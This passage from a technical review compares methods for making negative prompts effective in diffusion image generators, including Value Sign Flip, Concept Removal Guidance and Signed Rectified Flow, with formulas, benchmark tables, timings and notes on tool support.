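Suppose the negative prompt is "wheels". If that word's share is 0.6 in a region where a wheel is forming, the network subtracts a lot of "wheel" there. In a region of sky, the share might be only 0.02, so the region would barely change. The paper compares this to noise-canceling headphones, which play an inverted copy of the sound they detect.

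The key must keep its original sign, or the regions that look least like wheels would match the word best. When the researchers reversed the whole text representation instead, the exclusion had almost no effect. In newer models, the text and image share one long sequence, so the reversed values could distort the main prompt. To prevent this, the program keeps an ordinary copy of the negative prompt alongside the reversed one and lets only the image use the reversed copy.

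In one example, the researchers mapped which regions of the image matched "umbrella" while a model generated a group of people. At the fourth and fifth steps, the strongest matches were above the people's heads. Umbrellas appeared there without the exclusion but not with it.

The paper compares the method with two others that also work inside the attention layers. Both calculate the output for each prompt separately:

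- Negative-Away Steer Attention (NASA) subtracts a fixed fraction of the negative output from the positive one.
- Normalized Attention Guidance (NAG) pushes the positive output away from the negative one, then limits the size of the result and blends it with the original. It is mainly for improving quality, the usual purpose of copied lists.

NegGenBench, the paper's own test, consists of the 200 difficult prompt pairs mentioned earlier, in which the excluded thing is usually an essential part of the subject. ChatGPT wrote the pairs, and an AI model that can interpret images graded the pictures. The scores below run from 0 to 1, and a quality score under 0.90 usually means the picture is visibly damaged.

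| Method | Main prompt followed | Excluded thing absent | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No exclusion | 0.990 | 0.195 | 0.968 |
| Ordinary negative prompt, 28 steps | 1.000 | 0.300 | 0.956 |
| NAG | 0.993 | 0.220 | 0.968 |
| NAG, stronger settings | 0.975 | 0.320 | 0.901 |
| NASA | 0.970 | 0.380 | 0.867 |
| Value Sign Flip, quality settings | 0.980 | 0.420 | 0.986 |
| Value Sign Flip, strong settings | 0.870 | 0.545 | 0.952 |

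Value Sign Flip clearly did best, and its lead didn't depend on a single setting. When the researchers tried many settings for each method, the rival methods' quality scores fell to nearly 0.60 before they had removed the excluded thing from half the pictures. Value Sign Flip's quality score stayed above 0.90 until it had removed the excluded thing from about 60 percent.

When people checked 20 pictures per method, the excluded thing was absent from 11 made with the quality settings, five made with the stronger version of NAG and three made with NASA. The sample is small, but the result is consistent with the others.

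Value Sign Flip took about three seconds per picture. Generating a picture normally and then using an editing model to remove the unwanted object had a slightly lower success rate, 0.488, and took 55 seconds. GPT-4o had a higher success rate than either, 0.705, but took 47 seconds. Even the strong settings failed in nearly half the pictures, though a bicycle without wheels is a much harder request than a portrait without a gun.

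### Concept Removal Guidance

Choi and colleagues presented their own method, Concept Removal Guidance, in 2026. It leaves the picture alone until a score suggests that the excluded concept is present. For a single number at a single step, the score is:

score = (main − empty)² − (main − excluded)²

The score is high when the main prompt's prediction is far from the empty text's but close to the excluded text's. It is the squared distance from the empty text's prediction minus the squared distance from the excluded text's. With the usual predictions of 0.2 for the main prompt, 0.3 for the empty text and 0.5 for the excluded text, the score is 0.01 − 0.09, or −0.08. This is below a threshold of 0, so the method leaves the prediction unchanged. If the main prompt's prediction were 0.45, the score would be 0.0225 − 0.0025, or 0.02, and the method would make the smallest change that brings the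 score down to the threshold. Here that means moving the prediction from 0.45 to 0.40, halfway between the other two.

The full method adds up the differences across the whole picture and includes the scores from earlier steps. It gives extra weight to the current step, which it uses as a forecast of the finished picture. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, the researchers multiplied the correction by 1.8 because the minimum change was not robust enough.

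They tested it on prompts that other researchers had designed to get nudity past safeguards. The table shows the percentage of pictures that a nudity detector flagged, given as a range across three collections of these prompts.

| Model | No exclusion | Ordinary negative prompt | Dynamic Negative Guidance | Concept Removal Guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 66–95% | 18–45% | 14–23% | 3–16% |
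| Stable Diffusion XL | 44–75% | 6–21% | 3–15% | 2–8% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 49–68% | 9–20% | 2–18% | 2–9% |

The new method clearly outperformed an ordinary negative prompt in all three models, though the negative prompt also did surprisingly well. Safe Latent Diffusion, which had beaten negative prompting on milder prompts in 2023, left nudity in 51 to 89 percent of pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 even at its maximum setting.

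The researchers chose their seven exclusion terms by scoring candidate words on pictures from two of the collections they later used for testing. This could make the results look better than they would with an ordinary user's words. To check, they asked the chatbot Grok for eight terms instead. With those terms, the new method left nudity in 5 to 27 percent of pictures, compared with 18 to 42 percent for an ordinary negative prompt. The new method's advantage therefore doesn't depend on the handpicked list, although its worst result did depend on it.

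With harmless prompts, the benefit depends on the model. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the method kept pictures much closer to the originals than an ordinary negative prompt did, with distance scores of 36.1 against 51.7. In the two newer models, the scores were almost identical, at 44.8 for both methods in Stable Diffusion XL and 35.5 against 35.8 in Stable Diffusion 3. The researchers set the threshold for Stable Diffusion 3 at 0, which makes the method act more readily. Someone who uses a newer model and mainly wants exclusions to leave harmless pictures alone may therefore gain very little.

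The third prediction increased the time Stable Diffusion 1.4 took to make a picture by about 50 percent, from 3.20 seconds to 4.80. The increase was about 44 percent in Stable Diffusion XL and 35 percent in Stable Diffusion 3. Dynamic Negative Guidance took 4.82 seconds in Stable Diffusion 1.4.

### Signed Rectified Flow

An ordinary negative prompt uses the same network to describe both the wanted and the unwanted picture. Liao, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signed Rectified Flow*, proposed a rule that also allows a separately trained network, or "branch", for the unwanted pictures. The idea is to treat unwanted pictures as having negative probability:

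target = (1 + α) × wanted − α × unwanted

A probability can't be negative, so nobody can draw pictures from this target directly. Instead, the researchers derive a rule that starts from ordinary noise and stays out of the regions where the target is negative. It pushes away from the unwanted branch with this multiplier:

multiplier = α × r / (1 + α − α × r)

Here r is how likely the current noisy picture is under the unwanted branch, divided by how likely it is under the wanted one. With α = 1, the multiplier is about 0.01 when r is 0.02, 1 when r is 1, and 19 when r is 1.9. It grows without limit as r approaches 2, which creates a barrier around the unwanted pictures.

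Liao and colleagues prove that, under certain mathematical conditions, the exact rule never crosses the barrier. Real programs take steps of limited size, estimate the ratio and cap the multiplier, so the proof doesn't guarantee that a finished picture is safe. The proof also covers only what the unwanted branch has learned to represent. If that branch represents nudity poorly, the barrier is in the wrong place.

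The separate branch can supply information that the training data lacks. Liao and colleagues trained a path planner only on routes that avoided walls, and it still planned routes through them. Adding a branch trained on points inside the walls fixed this. Path planning is only loosely comparable to image generation, but F-Lite, an image generator trained only on safe-for-work images, also produced images that weren't safe for work.

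For nudity, Liao and colleagues trained two small add-ons for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the same unsafe prompts, one to produce safe pictures and the other to produce unsafe ones. On prompts designed to produce nudity, the share of pictures with nudity fell from 15.19 to 6.33 percent, while scores for visual appeal and for matching harmless prompts stayed about the same. These percentages would fit 12 and 5 pictures out of 79, a difference of just seven pictures. They compared the method with two other safety methods but not with an ordinary negative prompt, so it is unclear whether the second add-on was worth training.

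The method can also work without extra training, by using the main and negative prompts as the two branches and tracking the ratio during generation. The researchers tried this on a model called Z-Image and gave examples but no success rates. In one example, the main prompt described a large paper crane flying over a lake, and the negative prompt excluded "origami" and "folded paper". The crane kept its place in the scene but lost its folded look.

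On a standard set of labeled photographs, the version that estimates the ratio with a trained classifier took 11.3 percent longer than ordinary guidance. Training the classifier took about ten hours on eight graphics processors. The researchers give no timing for the version that uses only prompts, which estimates the ratio differently.

### Weapon words and copied lists

Choi and colleagues came closest to testing weapons. Their negative prompt for violence was "Bleeding, Blood, Gun, Weapon, Wounded", and they again used prompts designed to get past safeguards. Without a negative prompt, nearly all the pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 were disturbing. An ordinary negative prompt reduced the share to 63–76 percent, Dynamic Negative Guidance to 35–40 percent, and Concept Removal Guidance to 25–30 percent.

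Q16, which graded the images, flags disturbing content in general, so these figures don't show how many guns were left. A picture could lose its blood and keep its gun, or the reverse. The prompts also called for violence, so the test measures removal and doesn't show whether "gun" and "weapon" in a negative prompt affect an ordinary portrait.

There is even less evidence on long copied lists. One example from Liao and colleagues paired an anime portrait with 11 familiar terms, including "lowres", "bad anatomy" and "missing fingers". The paper shows the picture but gives no scores for it, and the list matched the subject. Nobody seems to have tested any of the four methods on a list like InstantID's, where most of the words are unrelated to the main prompt.

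Such a list could cause problems for the methods that calculate one strength for the whole negative prompt. If the list includes both "blurry" and "pet collar" and the picture is blurry, the blur may raise the estimate, and the program would then push harder against everything in the list, including the collar. Value Sign Flip should have less of this problem because it matches each region to each word separately. But the words of both prompts share the same attention, so a very long list could weaken the main prompt. The paper doesn't test this.

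Choi and colleagues tried giving each concept its own score. They excluded nudity and violence together but handled them one after the other, and each exclusion worked about as well as it had alone. This is encouraging because Xiang and colleagues had found that combining many kinds of harm in one list weakened the exclusion. However, the second concept added another 1.6 seconds per picture, and at that rate the 26 entries in InstantID's list would take about 45 seconds.

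### Which failures they could fix

Value Sign Flip addresses negative prompts that have no effect, since it works in fast models that can't use plain subtraction. The other three methods probably can't help in those models because they need separate predictions from the main and negative prompts. In slower models, they can leave a negative prompt with no effect if they underestimate how much of the excluded thing is present, as Dynamic Negative Guidance did in Choi and colleagues' test.

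Dynamic Negative Guidance and Concept Removal Guidance might also prevent inversion. The inducing effect depends on a strong push before there is anything to remove, and both methods should push weakly or not at all at that point. Signed Rectified Flow, by contrast, applies some push from the start unless α is very small, because both branches start from the same noise, so the ratio begins at 1 and the multiplier equals α.

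Waiting is also risky, because Ban and colleagues found that a negative prompt that starts too late can't remove the object. The estimate therefore has to rise early enough for the prompt to work. Repeating their glasses experiment with each method would test for both problems.

None of the four methods fixes leakage from the main prompt, because they change only how the program uses the negative prompt. Moving an exclusion from the main prompt to the negative prompt helps only somewhat on hard cases. On NegGenBench, Qwen-Image left out the excluded thing in 10 percent of pictures when the exclusion was in the main prompt and in 19 percent when it was in the negative prompt.

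Signed Rectified Flow is the most direct attempt to limit overshoot, which could contribute to displacement, where one kind of unwanted picture replaces another. In simple two-dimensional tests, a strong constant push drove points into regions with almost no wanted examples, while Signed Rectified Flow kept them among the wanted ones. Whether it prevents displacement is unknown.

Choi and colleagues' results include a partial check for displacement. When they excluded only nudity, the share of pictures from violent prompts that were disturbing fell slightly, from at least 96 percent to between 87 and 91 percent. But the share had little room to rise. A better check would be to look for blood and injuries in the pictures from which the method had removed nudity.

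### Use in image tools

Value Sign Flip is the easiest of the four for ordinary users to try. The researchers released it in August 2025 with an add-on for ComfyUI, according to *VSF*. People also use NAG, through the add-on that gave Krea 2 Turbo a working negative prompt. The code for Dynamic Negative Guidance is public, but running it takes some programming.

No commercial image service appears to have announced that it uses any of the four, though some may, since companies like Midjourney don't publish their guidance formulas. But the extra computing time would be expensive for a service that generates millions of pictures, and the settings don't transfer easily between models. Concept Removal Guidance needed a weight of 16 on the current step for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1,024 for Stable Diffusion 3. The developers of a tool that offers many models would have to find new values for each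 one, or users would copy settings tuned for a different model.
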